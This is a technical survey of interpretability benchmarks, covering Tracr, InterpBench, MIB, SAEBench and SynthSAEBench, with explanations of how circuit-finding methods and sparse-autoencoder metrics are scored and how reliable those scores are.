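A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Attention heads and MLPs, which are small feedforward networks, take turns reading from this list and adding to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, while MLPs transform the information at a single position. Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a language with one kind of instruction for each of these components. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, so Tracr turns it into an MLP. A select-aggregate operation chooses some positions and averages their values, so Tracr turns it into an attention head.

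One of the example programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its first step marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. Its second step averages the marks from the start up to the current position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the tokens lead to the marks and the marks lead to the fractions.
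2. It works out every value that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the parts to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
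6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so this one has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. The correct circuit runs from the input through the first MLP and the second attention layer to the output. A circuit-finding method is clearly wrong if it includes an idle layer or leaves out a working one.

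Lindner and his co-authors regard success on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method, not full validation, because nobody is likely to write a full language model as a RASP program.

### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero. Each variable also has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks are thought to use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions. For the program that counts "x" tokens, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the weight distributions of a compiled network and an ordinarily trained one was 6.87 (identical distributions would give 0). A circuit method whose settings suit the compiled network may do badly on the trained one.

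Lindner and colleagues had tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights unchanged. The "x" counter needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14 to perform about as well as before. The matrix kept the variables the task required and discarded others, such as whether a token was "a".

Compression preserved a program that sorts numbers less faithfully. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. The original network has one dimension for each position and records where a number should go by switching on the matching dimension. The compressed network seems to record the position as a single number, so the program is no longer an exact description of how the network works. Any training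 that makes a compiled network more natural carries this risk.

### Training a network to keep its circuit

InterpBench addresses this problem by training new networks while repeatedly checking their inner workings with interchange interventions, a form of patching. The notation $M(b;\, V \leftarrow s)$ means the output of a model $M$ on a base input $b$ when the activations of one part $V$ are replaced with those from a source input $s$.

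Let $H$ be the compiled transformer and $L$ the new network. Each working part $V$ of $H$ has a counterpart $\Pi(V)$ in $L$. Training minimises a weighted combination of three losses, where $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \ell\big(y_b,\; L(b)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(H(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\; L(b;\, \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

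$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; L(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

The first loss trains the new network to answer correctly, and the second trains it to respond to a swap as the compiled network does. Both come from an earlier method by Geiger and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues added the third, in which $U$ is a part of $L$ outside the circuit, so swapping it should leave the answer unchanged.

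The third loss is necessary to penalise a network for using parts outside its intended circuit. Suppose the task is to compute $3x + 2$. The network has one part in the circuit, $A = 3x$, and two outside it, $B = x$ and $C = -x$, and it outputs $A + B + C + 2$. Its answers are always right because $B$ and $C$ cancel. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Swapping $A$ gives $15 + 1 - 1 + 2 = 17$, as the program requires, so the first two losses are zero. But swapping $B$ gives $3 + 5 - 1 + 2 = 9$ when the answer should still be 5, so the third loss is not zero.

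InterpBench contains 86 trained transformers. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, and the programs for another 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. The last transformer performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary".

Gupta's team evaluated 16 of the program-based networks in detail. They trained each network until it passed every swap test, inside and outside the circuit, on a validation set. They then swapped the parts outside the circuit one at a time. Most of these swaps had no effect, and none changed more than 9% of the outputs. In networks trained without the third loss, some parts outside the circuit had large effects. For the "x" counter, the divergence from ordinary weights fell from 6.87 to 0.16.

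InterpBench's known circuits have a considerable advantage over circuits found by hand. Earlier comparisons of circuit methods had used a hand-found circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as the correct answer. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the model's parts one at a time, swapping a part inside the circuit changed 2.8% of outputs on average, compared with 0.9% for a part outside it. Some outside parts mattered more than some inside ones. Swapping the first MLP, which the original analysis had not studied, changed 99.9% of outputs, yet a method that included this MLP in the circuit would have been penalized.

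### How the circuit methods ranked

A circuit method usually gives each edge, or connection between two parts, a score for its importance. The edges above a chosen threshold form the circuit. To avoid choosing a threshold, InterpBench uses the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included as the threshold falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

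$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}] + \tfrac12 \Pr[s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}}]$$

If the true edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and the false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

The benchmark compared five methods. ACDC works backwards from the output, swaps the activations on each edge and removes the edge if the output barely changes. Subnetwork probing (SP), which has separate versions for nodes and edges, uses gradient descent to learn which parts it can switch off. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of every swap. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does for inputs.

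ACDC did best. The table shows the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network is better than another method's score on a randomly chosen network, and the p-value of the difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| SP on nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| SP on edges | 0.54 | 0.028 |

The team conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both versions of SP but not distinguishable from EAP-IG. But its advantage over SP on edges is tiny and comes from one of ten pairwise comparisons on 16 networks, so the top three methods are better treated as roughly equal. ACDC's advantage over SP on nodes is a more useful result, because earlier tests on a few tasks had found no significant difference between the two.

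EAP's failure may have more to do with the networks than with the method. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks and suggest that training until every swap test succeeds may have caused them. A method that depends on a single gradient would then do worse on these networks than on ordinary ones.

They also ran ACDC on the compiled versions of the same programs. In all but five cases, it recovered edges at least as well in the compiled models as in the trained networks, so testing only on compiled models would usually overstate the method's performance. But the trained networks are tiny, and each performs only one task. The team view InterpBench as a worst-case check because they think a method that can't find the circuit here won't find faithful ones in large language models. EAP's small gradients are a reason to doubt that this is always true.

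### MIB and its two faithfulness scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to ordinary language models with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). It has one track for locating circuits and another for locating single variables inside a model.

MIB's four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so they test only whether a model can handle the format. The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a small transformer that Mueller's team trained by InterpBench's method to perform IOI with a known circuit.

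Nobody knows the true circuits of the four ordinary models, so MIB measures how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full network $N$. Everything outside the circuit gets its activations from a counterfactual input, which is an altered version of the prompt. For IOI, the altered prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for a competing one, and let $\varnothing$ be the network with every part swapped. Then

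$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit that does nothing has $f = 0$, and one that matches the full network has $f = 1$. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the correct answer.

According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding all the parts that affect it, including harmful ones. MIB has a separate score for each. If $C_k$ is a circuit with a share $k$ of the network's edges, the circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance are

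$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. For example, if $f$ is 1.5 for all circuits up to half the network and 1 for larger ones, the CPR is 1.25, better than a perfect copy's score of 1, but the CMD is 0.25. In practice, MIB measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines.

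These scores can be computed without choosing a circuit size, but they give little weight to small circuits. Suppose a method's circuits recover none of the model's behavior with up to 5% of the edges, and all of it with 10% or more. The method's CMD is only about 0.07, although it would be useless to a researcher who wanted a circuit small enough to study.

### Circuit results on known and ordinary models

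MIB includes a version of EAP that estimates how much $m$ would fall if the edge from part $u$ to part $v$ carried its counterfactual activation $a'_u$ instead of the normal $a_u$:

$$(a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

This is the internal equivalent of gradient times input. The team also tried replacing $a'_u$ with the part's average activation, or with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. The two versions of EAP-IG average the gradients along a path, one between inputs and the other between activations. Exact edge patching performs each swap instead of estimating it. Information flow routes (IFR) follow similarities between activations without intervening, and uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over the edges.

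The first score column in the table gives AUROC on the model with the known circuit (higher is better). The other score columns give CMD on ordinary models (lower is better). A dash means the method was too slow or needed too much memory.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Easy science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
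| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| EAP, trained constant | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 | – | – |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Node patching, estimated | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Node patching, IG | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
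| IFR | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues recommend EAP-IG on inputs, which had the best average on both CMD and CPR. Node methods did badly because including one node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so their circuits cannot be as small. A circuit can have a high CPR without being faithful to the full model. On IOI, EAP-IG on inputs reached a CPR of 3.70 with Gemma, which means its circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full model did.

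Exact edge patching was the best method on GPT-2, but it was poor on Qwen and worse than random on the known circuit, where it tended to rank false edges above true ones. The team had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. For instance, edges that duplicate each other would all look unimportant.

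The ranking of methods on the known circuit partly carries over to Qwen but not to GPT-2. Leaving out the random scores, the known-circuit column has a rank correlation of 0.62 with the Qwen column and −0.08 with the GPT-2 column. The GPT-2 and Qwen columns have a correlation of only 0.31 with each other, so the order of the methods varies from model to model, and the known-circuit model is not an obvious outlier. These correlations are based on ten methods and one task, and much of the disagreement comes from exact edge patching.

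EAP came last in InterpBench, but in MIB it scored slightly higher than EAP-IG-inputs on the network with a known circuit and nearly as high on several of the ordinary models. This supports the suspicion that InterpBench's small gradients put EAP at a disadvantage, although MIB tested only one network with a known circuit.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness depends on what replaces the parts outside it. Mueller's team credit *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) with the point that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, if an altered IOI prompt contains a random name, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random one, not produce the right name from scratch. Both prompts call for a name, so the parts outside the circuit can still supply the information that the next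 word should be a name.

InterpBench provides direct evidence of the problem, because its circuits are known in advance. Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the true circuit and measured how often the network still gave the right output. The table shows some results for two kinds of ablation.

| Task | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens so far | 0.000 | 0.131 |
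| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| Removing repeated tokens | 0.829 | 0.527 |
| Reversing words | 0.837 | 0.548 |
| Abbreviating words | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| Judging sentiment from emojis | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Based on these scores, a researcher who did not already know the answers would have rejected the correct circuit for the "x" counter. For most of the other tasks, changing only the type of ablation changed the circuit's scores substantially, and neither type always gave better scores.

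Setting parts outside the circuit to zero can change the output because the strictness loss allows those parts to make a constant contribution. If an outside head adds 2 to every output, swapping its activations between inputs changes nothing, but setting them to zero lowers every output by 2. Replacing activations with their averages preserves such constants, so any errors it causes need another explanation. They may arise because the main 16 networks were trained with only one outside part swapped at a time, and small errors from several parts can add up.

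The score of 0.000 also depends on a strict standard, which counts an output as wrong if it moves by 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.25, the "x" counter's accuracy was 84.1%, and with 0.5 it was 98.9%. The 98.9% figure means little, because a network that always output 0.5 would be within 0.5 of every possible fraction.

Alternatively, the circuits may not be quite true. Gupta's team acknowledge this possibility for the zero-ablation results, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. For 69 later networks, they changed the training to swap a random half of the parts outside the circuit at once. This discourages a network from keeping spare parts there that take over when others fail.

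MIB addresses the objection by fixing the counterfactual for every example and publishing the pairs, so that everyone tests circuits against the same contrast. Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual activations to zeros or added noise because the network produces them on some input. They also keep one set of prompts private to try to prevent methods from being tuned to the test. For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public set.

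Fixing the counterfactual makes scores comparable, but each score applies only to that contrast. It also favours methods that use the same kind of swap. On GPT-2, EAP scored better with counterfactual activations (a CMD of 0.03) than with averages (0.28). The team expected this gap because the first setting matches the test. On the known circuit, where the test is whether the edges are correct, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). The large gap on GPT-2 is therefore not proof that EAP finds more accurate circuits with counterfactual swaps.

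### Locating a causal variable

MIB's second track is about finding where a model stores a piece of information. A researcher first writes a simple algorithm that the model might follow and picks one of the algorithm's variables. They then choose features of the model's activations that might hold this variable. They test this choice by performing the same interchange intervention on the algorithm and the model and checking whether the outputs agree.

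For addition, the algorithm might carry a one, as people do on paper. In $17 + 25$, the digits 7 and 5 make 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In $30 + 47$, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on $17 + 25$ but take the carry from $30 + 47$, it outputs 32. The researcher runs the language model on $17 + 25$ too, replacing only the chosen features with their values from $30 + 47$. If the model also answers 32, this is evidence that the features hold the carry. The score is the share of input pairs on which the two agree. For an algorithm $H$ with variable $X$, a language model $N$ with features $\Pi_X$, and a set $D$ of pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual $c$, it is

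$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,H(b;\,X \leftarrow c) = N(b;\,\Pi_X \leftarrow c)\,\big]$$

The pairs have to separate the variable from whatever usually accompanies it. In one colour question, the right answer is D, the fourth option. In its counterfactual, the options are labelled E, Z, F and L, and the right answer is F, the third option. If the features encode the answer's position, swapping in their values from the counterfactual should make the model output C, the third option in the original question. If they encode the answer's letter, the model should output F.

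The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong without such pairs. Suppose a translation model has a neuron that controls whether it uses masculine words, and in all the available examples every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and no experiment on those examples can distinguish the two. Only the first reading would suggest that the model is biased.

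### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and learned directions

Mueller's team compared several ways of dividing an activation vector into features. The simplest is to swap the full vector, and another is to use its individual dimensions, called neurons in MIB. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions in which the activations vary most, and SAEs use the entries of their learned dictionaries. For neurons, principal components and SAE features, the team trained a mask to select those that best matched the variable.

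Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. It rotates the activation vector $h$ with a matrix $Q$ and swaps the first $k$ entries of $Q^\top h$. $Q$ is trained so that the model's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations stores a variable, while their difference stores something else. Swapping either neuron would disturb both, but DAS can swap the sum without changing the difference.

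The table gives the percentage of agreement, averaged over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets. The continent column comes from RAVEL, an existing benchmark about facts such as a city's country, continent and language. This track adds RAVEL to the four main tasks.

| Features | Answer position, colour questions, Gemma | Answer position, science questions, Llama | Continent of a city, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
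|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 74 (84) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Neurons | 56 (76) | 69 (82) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| PCA | 55 (74) | 72 (83) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| SAE | 48 (57) | 55 (67) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| Full vector | 43 (69) | 47 (72) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best for nearly every variable. SAE features usually did worse than neurons. MIB reports both for 16 combinations of model and variable, and the average over layers was lower for SAE features in 14, equal in one and higher in one, with a mean gap of about 6 percentage points. In the best layer, SAE features beat neurons in four cases, including the continent variable on both Gemma and Llama.

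This is a fair test of whether SAEs give each meaningful variable its own feature, as researchers hope. However, Mueller and colleagues used publicly available SAEs and did not search thoroughly for the best settings. An SAE also fails to reproduce part of each activation vector, and MIB leaves that remainder at its value for the base input. If the remainder contains some information about the variable, the swap is incomplete. Neurons don't have this problem, because together they make up the whole vector. Still, this is a real weakness of SAEs for anyone who wants to use them to control a model, so it makes sense for the benchmark to count it.

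DAS has an advantage because its training directly maximises the score. MIB tests it on separate prompts, which guards against memorisation. Running DAS on a transformer with random weights would also help, by showing how much agreement such a flexible search can produce when the model has learned nothing.

Some scores make a method look better than it is. In RAVEL, the swap should change the answer for only half of the prompts, since the others ask about a different attribute, so leaving the model alone would score about 50%. When the attribute was a city's country, neurons averaged 50% on Gemma and SAE features 48%, so neither did better than no intervention. When the variable was the answer itself, swapping the full vector often scored 100% in its best layer. That is easy in a late layer, where the vector at the last token already holds the model's answer, and it does not show which features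 within the vector matter.

The results for the carry are the hardest to interpret. No method found it in Gemma, where the averages ran from 30% to 33%, which the team consider no better than chance. They see only faint signs of success on Llama. Llama reads a number of this size as one token, while Gemma reads each digit separately, which may explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry a one at all, or may store the carry in a form that none of these methods can pick out. Nobody knows how either model adds, so a low score could mean either that the method missed the carry or that there was no carry to find.

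## SAEBench and SynthSAEBench: scoring sparse autoencoders and testing the scores

In MIB, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually located a model's variables less accurately than single neurons did. But that test covers only a few variables, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of dictionary entries, so SAE designers need a broader score to tell whether a new design is better than an old one. Ideally, they would compare the entries with the features the language model uses, but nobody has a list of those features, so they rely on proxy metrics.

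### Why reconstruction error is not enough

Researchers call the entries of an SAE's dictionary latents, to distinguish them from the model's own features. If $\hat h$ is an SAE's approximation of an activation vector $h$ and $z_j$ are the values of its latents, training in the simplest design minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most latents inactive. The average number of active latents is called L0. For years, designers mainly compared SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0.

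A low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the model's features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 by keeping a separate latent for each activation, which would explain nothing.

Sparsity can also make the latents worse by causing feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept would activate both on the word "pig". It can activate just one if the "pig" latent represents both concepts and the "mammal" latent activates only on other mammals. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, but anyone who uses the "mammal" latent to find mammals will miss the pigs.

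### How SAEBench scores an SAE

Karvonen's team trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight metrics. Three of the metrics measure reconstruction, absorption, and whether an SAE can help remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and the other five are more general.

Sparse probing checks whether individual latents match known concepts, such as French text. It finds the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on only those latents, and reports the classifier's accuracy. The main results use $k=1$.

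In automated interpretation, a language model describes latents, as in the tests on random transformers, but each description is scored on how well it predicts which whole passages activate the latent, rather than which tokens. RAVEL, which MIB also uses, tests whether replacing latent values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest.

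Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. The team train it on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it can use gender to predict profession. They then set the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the same classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

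where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{removed}}$ are the accuracies before and after removal, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and the ideal classifier reaches 0.95, the score is $0.15/0.30 = 0.5$.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes. The team train a separate classifier for each of five professions and remove the latents that matter most to one of them. Let $D_{ij}$ be the drop in the accuracy of classifier $j$ when the latents for class $i$ are removed. Then

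$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

If removing the accountant latents costs the accountant classifier 0.20 and the others 0.02 on average, accountants contribute 0.18. (The paper's formula uses changes in accuracy instead of drops, which would make a good score negative.)

SCR and TPP set latents to zero because this is a stricter test than pushing them to new values. Pushing one or two latents can change a model's behaviour even if many others also represent the concept, whereas zeroing removes the concept only if the tester has found every latent that represents it. The main results come from zeroing 20 latents.

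At the usual levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It trains nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own, so the smallest set tends to learn general concepts. It reconstructed activations slightly less well than simpler designs did, so anyone choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation, but for most designs they worsened absorption and SCR.

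One result in the appendix should have raised doubts about TPP. SAEs for a Pythia model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because classifiers on the random model start with lower accuracy. But lower initial accuracy leaves less to lose, which should make a high TPP score harder to reach.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

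In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped make SAEBench, audited the five general metrics and a newer one called sae-probes. The newer metric is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and trains the classifiers more carefully.

He first scored one SAE five times, changing only the random seed. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models. Since the SAE stayed the same, any spread in the scores is noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. With $s$ estimated from only five runs, two SAEs must differ by at least

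$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
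| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP is even less informative with 10 latents removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. The average score was 0.025, and the smallest reliable difference would be about 0.04, which is larger than the average score itself.

### Do scores improve as an SAE trains?

A metric needs to separate good SAEs from bad ones as well as have low noise. Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs on Gemma-2-2B and scored each at 28 points during training. Scores for reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL all improved as training went on. TPP scores measured with 50 or more latents removed fell over training for all four SAEs. SCR scores fell for two of the four, even with 10 latents removed.

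A falling score may not always be a fault, though Chanin regards it as a clear one. Longer training could spread a concept over more latents, so removing a fixed number of them would work less well. The lower score would then reflect a real change, as may also happen with SCR when dictionaries grow. To rule this out, we need to know the true features.

He also measured how well each metric separated the four SAEs by dividing the spread between their average scores by the jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent, and 1.8 for automated interpretation. SCR reached about 3.5 with few latents removed, so a metric can separate SAEs fairly consistently and still move in the wrong direction during training.

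Designers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds, and measured how much of the variation in each score came from each source. For sae-probes with one latent, 27% came from the setting, 8% from the training seed and 65% from fluctuations between checkpoints. For SCR with 10 latents removed, only 9% came from the setting. The setting accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes.

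For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. As Chanin acknowledges, this is weaker evidence than it seems. If each winner were picked at random from the four SAEs, all three would differ three times in eight, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. The four SAEs may also have been almost equally good, leaving little to detect. Their reconstruction errors did differ consistently, but SAEBench was meant to improve on reconstruction error as a measure.

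### Activations built from a known dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with artificial activations whose features they know. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and builds each activation vector as follows:

1. Every feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ of length 1. Because the features are in superposition, their directions overlap slightly. On average, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to it.
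2. For each sample, the program draws correlated normal variables $g_i$, and feature $i$ becomes active if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how common the feature should be, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. The correlations make some features tend to appear together.
3. The program then enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. "Poodle" would need "dog", for example, and would exclude "beagle".
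4. Each active feature gets a random strength $c_i$, and the vector is the sum

$$h = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active in a typical sample.

Two measures compare an SAE with the true dictionary. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The F1 score measures whether each latent is active at the same times as its closest feature. Both are 1 for a perfect SAE.

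### Checking the metrics against the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and compared their metric scores with their true quality. He built artificial versions of the tasks, such as detecting whether a particular feature is active, or whether two particular features are both active. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text, so he could not check them this way.

On tasks that combined features, sparse probing ranked SAEs much as MCC did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 when the classifier could use 16 latents. Scores on the easier tasks were too close to the maximum to distinguish the SAEs well. For single features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

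The results for TPP and SCR depended on how many latents he removed.

| Rank correlation with MCC | 10 removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to have lower SCR scores. Karvonen's team had already warned that their results are unreliable at 500, but SCR was also negatively correlated with SAE quality at 50, which is within the range they considered consistent. At 10, SCR tracked quality reasonably well among the trained SAEs, but an artificial SAE with the correct dictionary and perfect activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Choosing designs by their SCR scores could therefore favor a worse SAE.

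TPP is harder to judge because the two checks gave opposite results. With 500 latents removed, it fell during training on Gemma but rose with MCC on the artificial data. Chanin also repeated the tests on three variants of the artificial data. With 10 latents removed, and with the deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect one included, TPP's correlation with MCC was 0.18 on the standard data and between 0.65 and 0.77 on the variants. SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, and unrelated rankings of five items often correlate at 0.5 or more by chance.

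Chanin advises against using either metric. Noise alone is enough reason to avoid TPP when few latents are removed. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six.

However, one of Chanin's controls reveals a serious gap in sae-probes. He shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent was active at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. In another control, he gave the SAE random weights but kept the same L0. He ran these tests on fewer tasks, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

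| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three metrics use only the encoder, so they cannot detect that every direction is wrong. Steering a model with this SAE would push it in arbitrary directions. RAVEL detects the damage and has little noise, so it is sensible to use it alongside sae-probes. However, nobody can check RAVEL against known features in the same way. The last column shows that random weights alone reach 0.745 on sae-probes.

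### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used SynthSAEBench to compare SAE designs. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores.

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses them one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and then picks the best fit for the remainder. When directions overlap, the best fit may be a feature that is not there. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions

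$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$$

If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation is $(1,1)$. Its projection is 1 on each of the true directions and 1.41 on $d_3$, so Matching Pursuit picks feature 3. That feature alone gives an essentially perfect reconstruction, but the SAE has missed both active features and reported an inactive one.

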